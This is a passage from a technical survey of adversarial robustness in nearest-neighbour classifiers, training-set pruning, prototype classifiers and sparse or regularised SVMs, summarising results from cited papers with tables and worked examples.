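Suppose ten training points lie on a line, with points labelled negative at −5, −4, −3, −2 and −1 and points labelled positive at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. An eleventh point, at 3.2, is mislabelled negative. The table shows what happens to the input 3, whose correct label is positive.

| Classifier | Positive side wrongly classified | Smallest change that flips the input 3 |
|---|---|---|
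| One neighbour, all points | 3.1 to 3.6 | 0.1 |
| Three neighbours, all points | None | 3 |
| One neighbour, without the stray point | None | 3 |
| One neighbour, without the point at 3 | 2.6 to 3.6 | Already wrong |

With one neighbour, the stray point creates a small adversarial region deep inside the positive class. Using three neighbours removes this region because the points around the stray outvote it. Deleting the stray also removes the region, but deleting the correct point at 3 makes the problem worse, even though both deletions leave ten points. A random deletion has a 1 in 11 chance of removing the stray.

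With a second stray point at 3.3, the region would reappear when using three neighbours, and removing it would take five. A Gaussian-kernel SVM with a short length scale and a high C can form the same kind of region around a mislabeled point. A lower C makes this less likely.

### How many neighbours should vote

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, worked out when nearest neighbours are robust. They measure robustness at an input by the distance to the closest input that gets a different answer. If k stays fixed and either label can occur around an input, this distance shrinks to zero as the training set grows. (The theorem also needs the inputs to have a density and the label probabilities to vary smoothly.)

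An attacker can choose any point near the input, and more data puts more separate groups of k neighbours within reach. Eventually the wrong label wins the vote in one of them. If 5% of labels are wrong at random, at least two of three neighbours are wrong in about 0.7% of groups, so an attacker who can reach 1,000 separate groups should find about seven where the wrong label wins. With nine neighbours, the wrong label wins in only about one group in 30,000, but enough data will still produce one.

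With the same 5% of wrong labels, a one-neighbour classifier's robustness falls to zero, but its ordinary accuracy on new, equally noisy labels still approaches about 90.5%. A fixed k is enough for robustness where the labels around an input have no noise.

With noisy labels, Wang and colleagues prove that nearest neighbours become as robust as the most accurate possible classifier if k grows at least about as fast as

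√(d · n · log n),

where d is the number of features and n the number of training points. The theorem leaves a constant unspecified. If it is 1, then 2,000 points with two features call for about 174 neighbours, and 2,000 images of 784 pixels call for about 3,450, more than the whole training set. Wang and colleagues consider such values too high to use, and they leave open whether k really has to grow so fast.

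Small increases in k seem to help too. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, measured the average distance from correctly classified test inputs to the nearest adversarial example they could find. On all nine of their datasets, this distance was greater with three neighbours than with one, by 7% to 123%. The stored points were the same, so only local dependence changed. Part of the increase may be an artefact, because their attack was exact for one neighbour but approximate for three, where it could have missed closer examples. Still, both the theory and the measurements suggest that depending on very few points locally makes a model easier to fool when labels are noisy.

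This weakness comes from fitting the noise, and both sparse and dense models can have it. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) proves that every classifier that fits all its training labels is highly vulnerable when the label noise is uniformly random, the inputs come from a bounded region and the sample is large enough. Its experiments suggest that natural labeling mistakes do less harm than uniform noise. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) reports that networks trained on adversarial examples fail to fit some mislabeled images and some unusual but correctly labeled ones.

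### Deleting points until the classes separate

Since a large k is impractical, Wang and colleagues kept a single neighbour and cleaned the training set instead. Their method has three steps:

1. Take a vote among the nearest neighbours of each training point, and accept the result only if the majority is large enough.
2. Mark a point as safe if its own label matches the accepted result there and at every training point within a distance r.
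3. Keep all the safe points and as many others as possible, without keeping any two points with opposite labels within r of each other.

In their experiments, a majority had to exceed 95%. For 2,000 training points, their formula calls for a vote among about 157 neighbours.

A safe point is more than r from every kept point with the opposite label, so no perturbation shorter than r/2 − τ can change the answer for a test input within τ of it. Wang and colleagues give twice this figure, r − 2τ, but that cannot be right in general, because the boundary between two points r apart is only r/2 from each.

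They tested the method on Halfmoon (two crescent-shaped clouds of points in two dimensions), on MNIST 1s and 7s, and on predicting the age of abalones from seven measurements. One white-box attack moved inputs straight towards the nearest training point of the other class. Another used FGSM on a smoothed version of the classifier built from the same training points. On Halfmoon and the abalones, the pruned classifier beat the ordinary one at every attack size. On the digits, it did slightly worse against small attacks and better against large ones.

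For transferred attacks, they trained two surrogates, a kernel classifier and a neural network, on labels obtained by querying the target. These attacks did less damage than the white-box ones, and the kernel classifier's attacks worked better than the network's. Pruning again helped on the Halfmoon and abalone datasets, but on the digits dataset the pruned classifier did worse against small attacks from the network.

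The pruned classifier's lower accuracy on clean images may explain much of that exception. It was right on at most 96.1% of clean digits, and the ordinary classifier on at least 98.0%. These bounds follow from the network surrogate's accuracy and how often it agreed with each target.

In the abalone results, the pruned classifier was easier to copy than the ordinary one, even though it was harder to fool. The kernel surrogate agreed with the pruned classifier on 90.9% of test inputs and with the ordinary one on 72.6%. For the network surrogate, the figures were 86.9% and 68.6%. These results also count against the explanation that pruning protected the model by making its boundary harder to guess, which is what the case for protection assumes about SVMs.

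### Why attacks from networks often miss

In the 2016 experiments by Papernot and colleagues, nearest neighbours were among the targets that resisted outside examples. Geometry suggests why. Let a be the stored point closest to the input x, and b a stored point from another class. A perturbation δ brings x closer to b than to a if

2δ · (b − a) > ‖x − b‖² − ‖x − a‖².

Only the part of δ that points from a towards b affects which of the two is nearer. This resembles gradient alignment, with b − a in place of the target's gradient. Brightening a pixel that is black in both stored images adds the same amount to both squared distances, so it doesn't change which image is nearer. Wang and colleagues saw this in their digit images, where attacks from kernel classifiers added a faint horizontal stroke or the shadow of a 7 to a 1, while attacks from the network spread small changes over many pixels.

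A classifier that resists transferred attacks can still be seriously vulnerable, because those attacks can miss much closer adversarial examples. A one-neighbour classifier divides the input space into cells, one around each stored point, and Yang and colleagues find the closest adversarial example exactly by searching every cell with a different label. In their comparison, attacks on a smoothed surrogate needed perturbations 1.5 to 6.4 times as large on average, depending on the dataset. For MNIST 1s and 7s, the average perturbation was 0.262 for the surrogate attack and 0.070 for the exact one.

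### Adversarial pruning on nine datasets

Yang and colleagues also simplified the deletion method. Their adversarial pruning keeps the largest possible set of training points in which points with different labels are at least 2r apart. For two classes, they find this set by linking every pair of differently labelled points closer than 2r, then deleting the fewest points needed to remove every link. A one-nearest-neighbour classifier trained on the remaining points withstands any perturbation smaller than r at those points.

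They scaled all features to between 0 and 1, reduced images to 25 features, and set r to 0.3 in L-infinity. The table shows seven of their nine datasets. The last column is the average distance to the nearest adversarial example after pruning, divided by the distance before.

| Dataset | Points deleted | Accuracy before and after | Gain in distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 10 of 483 (2%) | 95.0%, 95.0% | 1.41 times |
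| Fashion-MNIST, dresses and sandals | 1,523 of 12,000 (13%) | 100%, 98.0% | 1.19 times |
| MNIST, 1s and 7s | 1,879 of 13,007 (14%) | 97.5%, 96.5% | 1.39 times |
| Forest cover | 583 of 2,000 (29%) | 72.5%, 68.5% | 4.38 times |
| Diabetes | 189 of 568 (33%) | 69.5%, 66.0% | 4.69 times |
| Fashion-MNIST, T-shirts and shirts | 4,652 of 12,000 (39%) | 80.0%, 76.5% | 2.59 times |
| Halfmoon | 856 of 2,000 (43%) | 92.0%, 84.0% | 2.78 times |

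Datasets that lost more points generally gained more, but this doesn't show that having fewer points helped. Datasets with many close pairs of oppositely labelled points lose more points and also gain more separation.

The cancer data come closest to separating the effect of choosing which points to delete from the effect of having fewer points. Deleting ten points at random would leave any given pair of opposite points intact about 96% of the time, so it should hardly change the boundary. Deleting ten chosen points increased the average distance by 41%, so the choice of points must account for nearly all of that gain.

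Results at other values of r support the same conclusion. On Halfmoon, pruning with r = 0.1 deleted 298 points and increased the distance by a factor of 2.6. Raising r to 0.3 deleted 558 more points but increased the factor only to 2.8. On the forest data, raising r from 0.3 to 0.5 deleted just 33 more points and increased the factor from 4.4 to 5.2.

The largest gain in the table is also the least useful, because a model can become hard to fool by almost always giving the same answer. With heavier pruning, a three-neighbour classifier on the diabetes data gave every patient the same answer and scored 66.0%, the same as the pruned one-neighbour classifier.

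Pruning also increased the measured distance for three-nearest-neighbour classifiers, decision trees and random forests on every dataset. Yang and colleagues didn't test the pruned models against transferred attacks. But for one-nearest-neighbour classifiers and single trees, their attack finds the smallest perturbation that works, so no transferred attack can succeed with a smaller one.

### Random deletion as a control

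Neither team compared pruning with deleting the same number of points at random. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2020) includes an experiment that partly fills this gap, because deleting points at random from a large random sample is equivalent to drawing a smaller one. They used a noiseless version of Halfmoon in which the classes were already well separated, and varied only the size of the training set.

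As the training set grew, the share of test inputs on which a one-neighbour classifier was both correct and robust rose towards 100%. Randomly deleting training points would therefore have made it less robust. With the separation fixed, a smaller sample leaves test inputs farther from the nearest training point of their own class, so τ is larger and the bound r/2 − τ is smaller.

With more data, however, a histogram classifier fell towards 50% on the same measure. This method splits the space into boxes and takes a vote within each. It gives every empty box the same default label, and as the boxes shrink, an attacker can more easily push an input into an empty one.

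Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri also prove that after adversarial pruning, both nearest neighbours and a kernel-weighted vote approach the greatest robustness any classifier could achieve. The kernel must fade quickly with distance, and its length scale must shrink as the training set grows. A Gaussian kernel gives every training point some weight in every vote, while a one-neighbour classifier uses a single point, but once the classes are separated, this difference doesn't change the robustness they approach in the limit.

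Ramesh, Roy and colleagues (2025) included a proper random control for neural networks in *The Easy Path to Robustness*. They ranked training images by the average size of the loss's input gradient during training. Images with small gradients tend to be typical of their class and far from the decision boundary. The team trained networks on only these "easy" images and compared them with networks trained on the same number of random images. The table shows accuracy under a white-box PGD attack that can change each pixel by only a very small amount, about 0.003.

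| Images kept | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, easy | CIFAR-100, random | CIFAR-100, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 44.6% | 46.7% | 16.5% | 18.9% |
| 20% | 54.5% | 51.7% | 29.3% | 34.4% |
| 40% | 49.8% | 52.1% | 25.8% | 33.3% |
| 60% | 49.5% | 56.1% | 24.5% | 31.9% |

With training subsets of equal size, the easy images gave the more robust network in seven of eight comparisons, so the choice of points mattered independently of their number. But the easy images also lowered clean accuracy, which with 60% of CIFAR-10 was 89.6%, compared with 93.3% for the random images.

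The number of images can matter as well, but more images did not always help. In the random columns, robust accuracy rose as the subset grew from 5% to 20% of the data and then fell. When Ramesh and colleagues trained networks on adversarial examples and attacked them with a limit ten times as large, robust accuracy rose steadily with the size of the random CIFAR-10 subset, from 23.8% at 5% to 46.3% at 60%. None of these attacks was transferred from another model. *Query-Free Attacks on Industry-Grade Face Recognition Systems under Resource Constraints* (2018) found that attacks transferred less well from surrogates trained on less data.

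These results do not support the idea that an SVM's dependence on few points makes it more robust, because pruning and the easy subsets remove points near the boundary, which are the ones an SVM keeps. They also suggest that data quality could confound comparisons of SVMs across datasets. Removing noisy points would usually leave an SVM with fewer support vectors and a wider margin, so SVMs with few support vectors could be more robust only because their data were cleaner.

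### Learned prototypes and condensed data

A classifier can also depend on few points by replacing the training set with a small number of prototypes whose positions it learns. Each input gets the label of its closest prototype. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, treat the one-neighbour classifier as the special case in which every training point is a prototype. They report that using fewer, learned prototypes can make the classifier both more accurate and more robust. Training also moves the prototypes, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of having fewer points either.

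For a correctly classified input, the smallest successful perturbation is at least

½ · (distance to the nearest prototype of another class − distance to the nearest prototype of the correct class).

Adding a prototype of the correct class never lowers this bound, and adding one of another class never raises it. Having more prototypes can therefore raise the bound, lower it or leave it unchanged.

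The guarantee holds only in the space where the model measures distance. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) placed prototypes behind a deep network that converts an image into a list of features. If the network stretches small distances by at most a factor L, a guarantee of ε in the feature space becomes ε/L for the image. On MNIST, a model trained to limit this stretching kept 52.9% accuracy under a white-box PGD attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.20. Without this training, accuracy collapsed whether the final classifier used prototypes, a linear SVM or an ordinary linear layer.

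Dataset distillation goes further and replaces a training set with a few synthetic examples. *The Evolution of Dataset Distillation* (2025) calls the adversarial robustness of such data "relatively underexplored". One method it covers, GUARD, improves robustness by penalising curvature during distillation. Any robustness gained by training on GUARD's small synthetic set could therefore come from that penalty instead of the set's size.

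## Boundaries that use few features

An SVM whose boundary depends on few training points can still use almost every input feature. In *Difference of Convex programming in adversarial SVM*, Astorino, Gaudioso and colleagues (2025) trained a linear SVM on a carcinoma dataset with 36 samples and 7,457 features. The SVM could have at most 36 support vectors but gave non-zero weight to 6,863 features. Another SVM, trained on sonar readings, used all 60 features.

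### Dual norms

The best attacks on a linear score under L-infinity, L2 and L1 limits, described earlier, all follow from one rule. A perturbation δ changes the score f(x) = w·x + b by w·δ, and Hölder's inequality limits that change:

|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q · ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

An attacker with a budget of ε can always reach the limit, so the worst-case change in the score is

ε · ‖w‖_q.

The Lq norm is called the dual of the Lp norm. L2 is its own dual, while L1 and L-infinity are duals of each other. Dividing the size of the score by ‖w‖_q gives the smallest budget needed to reach the boundary.

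### Two models with the same L2 norm

Suppose model A has a weight of 0.1 on each of 100 features, and model B has a weight of 1 on one of those features and 0 on the other 99. Both weight vectors have an L2 norm of 1.

| Budget | Largest change in A's score | Largest change in B's score |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| L2, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| L1, 1 | 0.1 | 1 |

Small changes to every feature move the feature-sparse model's output a tenth as far as the other model's, while a large change to one feature moves it ten times as far. With 100 features and an L2 norm of 1, these are the largest possible differences between two models for either kind of change.

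But a model that uses more features may also start with a higher score. Suppose that, for some input, the feature that B uses equals 1 and the other 99 features either all equal 1 or all equal 0.05. The table shows the smallest budget that brings each model's score to zero.

| | A, other features at 1 | A, other features at 0.05 | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score without attack | 10 | 0.595 | 1 |
| L-infinity budget | 1 | 0.06 | 1 |
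| L2 budget | 10 | 0.6 | 1 |
| L1 budget | 100 | 5.95 | 1 |

B's sparsity gives it no advantage when all 100 features are equally informative, even under L-infinity, but when 99 of them are weak, B withstands an L-infinity attack about 17 times as large. If every feature supports the correct class, the L-infinity distance to the boundary is the average of the feature values, weighted by the absolute values of their weights. Dropping a feature increases that distance only if the feature's value is below this average.

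Experiments on MNIST fit this pattern. *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018) tested linear classifiers with different shares of zero weights. Under L-infinity attacks with a limit of 0.1 per pixel, sparser classifiers tended to be more accurate. Under L2 attacks, they were about as robust as the dense ones or slightly less so. Both comparisons became hard to interpret once the classifiers were so sparse that they lost accuracy on clean images. Training used the logistic loss, which gives some weight to every training point, so even the classifiers that used few features depended on all the training points.

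Inputs can also be sparse, with a few components carrying nearly all of the content. *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends* (2018) exploits this sparsity by adding a step before the classifier. For linear classifiers, the paper proves that this step usually reduces the impact of an attack to roughly K/N of its original size, where K is the number of components that matter and N is the total. If 50 of 784 components matter, about 6% of the impact would remain.

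Some attackers can change only a few features, such as a few words in an email. If they can change k features by up to t each, the score moves by at most t times the sum of the k largest absolute weights. Halving k doubles the change per feature needed against A but makes no difference against B. Astorino and colleagues measured this trade-off on synthetic data with ten features and 300 points. When their attack could change all ten features, the largest change averaged 42% of the input's largest value, and when it could change only five, 65%. Perfectly even weights would have required 84%. (The attack only had to push inputs inside the margin, so crossing the boundary would take larger changes.)

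### Transfer between models that use different features

Two linear models that use entirely different features have perpendicular weight vectors, so their gradient alignment is zero. An attack along one model's gradient changes only features that the other does not use, so the other's score stays the same. This is the clearest case in which sparsity blocks transfer, but it requires the models to use different features, and two SVMs with no support vectors in common usually still share most of their features.

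The protection is also easy to lose. Models A and B share one feature, and the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors is only 0.1. The table shows how far an attack built on one model moves the other's score, with the white-box figure in brackets.

| Budget | Built on A, used against B | Built on B, used against A |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 0.1 | 0.1 (0.1) | 0.01 (1.0) |
| L2, 1 | 0.1 (1) | 0.1 (1) |
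| L1, 1 | Usually 0 (1) | 0.1 (0.1) |

Under L2, each transferred attack has 10% of the effect of a white-box attack on the same target, as the cosine predicts. Under L-infinity, the attack built on A is as effective against B as a white-box attack, because it moves every feature by the full 0.1, including the one B uses. It would work equally well against any linear model whose non-zero weights have the same signs as A's. The attack built on B changes only one feature and has 1% of the effect of a white-box attack on A.

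Under L1, the direction in which attacks transfer well reverses. The attack on A can put its whole budget into any of 100 equally good features, so it has a 1 in 100 chance of choosing the one B uses. A surrogate that uses many features is therefore better for attacks that change every feature slightly, and a target that uses few features gains little protection from doing so if the attacker has such a surrogate.

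### Regularisation as protection against a chosen norm

Since the dual norm of the weights sets the worst-case damage, a natural defence is to penalise that norm during training. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that SVM training already does something close to this. If no straight boundary separates the training data, minimising

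c‖w‖ + Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ))

gives the same model as minimising the total hinge loss after an adversary has shifted the training points in the worst possible way. The adversary's shifts, measured in the dual norm, can add up to at most c over the whole training set. With the L2 norm, this is the standard SVM, apart from a change in how the penalty's strength is expressed.

The proof depends on how fast the hinge loss rises. When the classes cannot be separated, every possible boundary leaves at least one point on the wrong side, where the loss rises as fast as y·f(x) falls. An adversary who uses the whole budget on that point can raise the total loss by c‖w‖. Spreading the budget over several points cannot raise it more, because the hinge loss never rises faster than this at any point.

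The equivalence gives a weaker guarantee than it may seem, because all the training points share one budget. With c = 10 and 10,000 points, an adversary who divided the budget evenly could shift each point by only 0.001. An attacker at test time has a separate budget for each input. Xu and colleagues point out that giving each of m training points its own budget of c would allow a total of mc and could require a penalty up to m times as strong.

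The result also needs care with kernels. A Gaussian kernel can separate any set of distinct points, and then the penalised loss is only an upper limit on the worst-case loss. The shifts also take place in the larger space behind the kernel. For a Gaussian kernel, changing an input by δ moves it in that space by

√(2 − 2·exp(−‖δ‖²/(2σ²))),

which is never more than ‖δ‖/σ. Protection against shifts of size r in the kernel's space therefore covers input changes of up to rσ, so a longer length scale σ extends the same protection to larger changes. The number of support vectors does not enter the theorem for linear or kernel SVMs.

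The choice of norm determines how many features a linear SVM uses. An L1 penalty protects against L-infinity shifts and drives many weights to zero. To protect against L1 shifts, the SVM needs an L-infinity penalty, which limits the largest weight and tends to make all the weights equal in size. Both versions keep the hinge loss, so training points beyond the margin still have no effect on the boundary. An experimenter can therefore change a model's feature-sparsity while keeping the property that makes SVMs point-sparse.

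### Spam, malware and digits

In *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017) compared five linear SVMs that differed only in their penalty: L2, L-infinity, L1, an elastic net (L1 mixed with squared L2), and their own "octagonal" penalty (L1 mixed with L-infinity).

The two tasks were to detect spam from the presence or absence of 200 words and to detect malicious PDF files from counts of 114 keywords. For each task, models were trained on 250 legitimate and 250 malicious examples and tested on the same number of each, and the results were averaged over five repetitions. The attacker had full knowledge of the model and changed as few features as possible. In the PDF task, the attacker could only add keywords, because removing them might break the file.

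*Secure Machine Learning Against Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (Russu, 2017), a doctoral thesis that includes this comparison, lists how sparse and how even the weights were. Evenness is the average absolute weight divided by the largest, so it is 100% when all weights have the same size.

| Penalty | Spam: zero weights | Spam: evenness | PDF: zero weights | PDF: evenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
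| L2 (standard SVM) | 0% | 37% | 0% | 47% |
| L-infinity | 4% | 96% | 0% | 100% |
| L1 | 86% | 4% | 91% | 2% |
| Elastic net | 67% | 6% | 55% | 13% |
| Octagonal | 12% | 88% | 69% | 29% |

As the dual norm predicts, the SVM with the L-infinity penalty lost performance most slowly as the attacker changed more features. In the spam task, the L1 SVM's largest weight was 25 times its average, so changing a single well-chosen word could do far more damage to it. The octagonal SVM was reasonably secure on both tasks. On the PDF files it did better than the standard SVM, although its weights were less even and 69% of them were zero. Demontis and colleagues attribute this to the rule that the attacker cannot remove keywords, which the evenness measure does not take into account.

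When choosing settings for the SVM with each penalty, the team rewarded evenness and zero weights as well as accuracy. This may have widened the differences in the table.

The team also attacked one image of a 9 to make the SVMs read it as an 8. The table shows the scores after the attack, and a negative score means the attack succeeded. The L1 attack could change the pixels by a total of 2,000 grey levels, equal to changing about eight pixels from black to white. The L2 attack could change the image by up to 250 grey levels in L2 norm.

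| Penalty | Score after L1 attack | Score after L2 attack |
|---|---|---|
| L2 (standard SVM) | −0.19 | 0.24 |
| L-infinity | 1.1 | −0.84 |
| L1 | −4.2 | −0.083 |
| Elastic net | −0.68 | 1.8 |
| Octagonal | 0.032 | −0.11 |

Only the signs are comparable between rows, because each SVM has its own scale. The SVM with the L-infinity penalty withstood the L1 attack but not the L2 attack, while the standard SVM withstood only the L2 attack. The SVM with the L1 penalty failed against both, but its penalty is meant to resist L-infinity attacks, and neither attack was of that kind. These results also come from a single image, so they are only an illustration.

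### The same idea for kernel machines

*Secure Kernel Machines against Evasion Attacks* (Russu, Demontis and colleagues, 2016) had already argued that the right penalty can greatly improve a linear classifier's security, and that the choice of kernel is crucial for non-linear models. In the thesis, Russu recommends a Gaussian kernel against L2 attacks and a Laplacian kernel, exp(−γ‖x − x′‖₁), against L1 attacks.

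The argument for this rule uses a limit on how far an attack can lower the score:

Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ) · (1 − exp(−γ‖δ‖)),

where ‖δ‖ is the L1 norm for the Laplacian kernel and the squared L2 norm for the Gaussian. Here αᵢ is positive for malicious training points and negative for legitimate ones. The limit does not hold in general, because it ignores how much an input's score falls as it approaches legitimate points. Take a Laplacian kernel with γ = 1, a malicious point at 0 with a weight of 1 and a legitimate point at 4 with a weight of −1. Moving an input from 0 to 4 lowers its score by 1.96, but the formula gives a limit of 0.96.

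A limit that does hold for the Laplacian kernel is

(1 − exp(−γ‖δ‖₁)) · Σᵢ |αᵢ|,

which equals 1.96 in this example. It depends on the total size of the weights, and many small weights can have the same total as a few large ones. As with a linear SVM, having few support vectors does not by itself make the score harder to move.

The thesis does not test the rule for choosing a kernel. Its experiment on kernel machines compared three versions of an SVM with a Laplacian kernel, trained on 5,000 PDF files and tested on another 5,000. Weighting errors on malicious and legitimate files differently made the SVM more secure against attacks that add few keywords. Giving the two classes different values of γ also helped, but less. For linear SVMs, weighting errors differently had helped only slightly, and the choice of penalty had mattered much more.

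### Telling 3s from 8s with fewer pixels

Unlike these tests of penalties and kernels, the experiments in *Enablers Of Adversarial Attacks in Machine Learning* used transferred attacks. Izmailov, McDaniel and colleagues (2018) trained a linear SVM, a Gaussian-kernel SVM and a neural network to tell 3s from 8s in MNIST, and transferred attacks between models while reducing the number of features. With all 784 pixels, the linear SVM had an error rate of about 3% on clean images, and the other two about 1%.

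The attack picked a pixel at random, changed it slightly, and kept the change if the surrogate's score moved towards the other class. It repeated this until the score changed sign or no allowed changes remained. Each pixel could change by at most a set percentage, up to 50%.

Attacks built on the linear SVM barely affected the other two models. Izmailov and colleagues attribute this to when the attacks stopped, which is a simpler explanation than SVMs and networks having different weak directions. Each attack stopped as soon as it had fooled its own surrogate, and the linear SVM was easy to fool. The median attack took 903 steps against it, compared with 1,699 against the kernel SVM and 1,911 against the network. An image that had just crossed the linear SVM's boundary had usually changed too little to cross the others. The 2016 experiments on transfer between SVMs had a similar problem.

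Izmailov and colleagues then removed pixels that varied little between images. These pixels carry almost no information about the digit, but a linear model can still give them weight, which an attacker can exploit. Removing them left 298 pixels and hardly changed the error rates under attack.

Next, they kept only the 17 pixels most informative about the digit, and error rates under attack fell substantially. This drop fits the rule for L-infinity attacks, since a limit on each pixel allows far less total change when only 17 pixels count. The linear SVM was still slightly less accurate than the other models on clean images, but it became relatively more resistant as the attacks grew. All the models were still far from secure, and at the largest budget one set of attacks raised the error rate on 3s from 3.4% to 93%.

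The stopping rule may also explain part of the linear SVM's relative gain. With 17 pixels, the non-linear models became easier to fool, so attacks built on them could stop sooner, and the examples transferred to the linear SVM could contain smaller changes. All three models used the same 17 pixels, so using few features cannot by itself explain why the linear SVM gained more than the others.

Izmailov and colleagues also chose the 17 pixels for how informative they were and did not compare them with 17 random ones. As with the pruned training sets, the benefit could come more from removing the less informative pixels than from using fewer pixels. They do not report the number of support vectors, but it may well have risen, because with fewer pixels to tell the digits apart, more training images probably fell inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary. The linear SVM could therefore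 have come to depend on fewer features but more training points.
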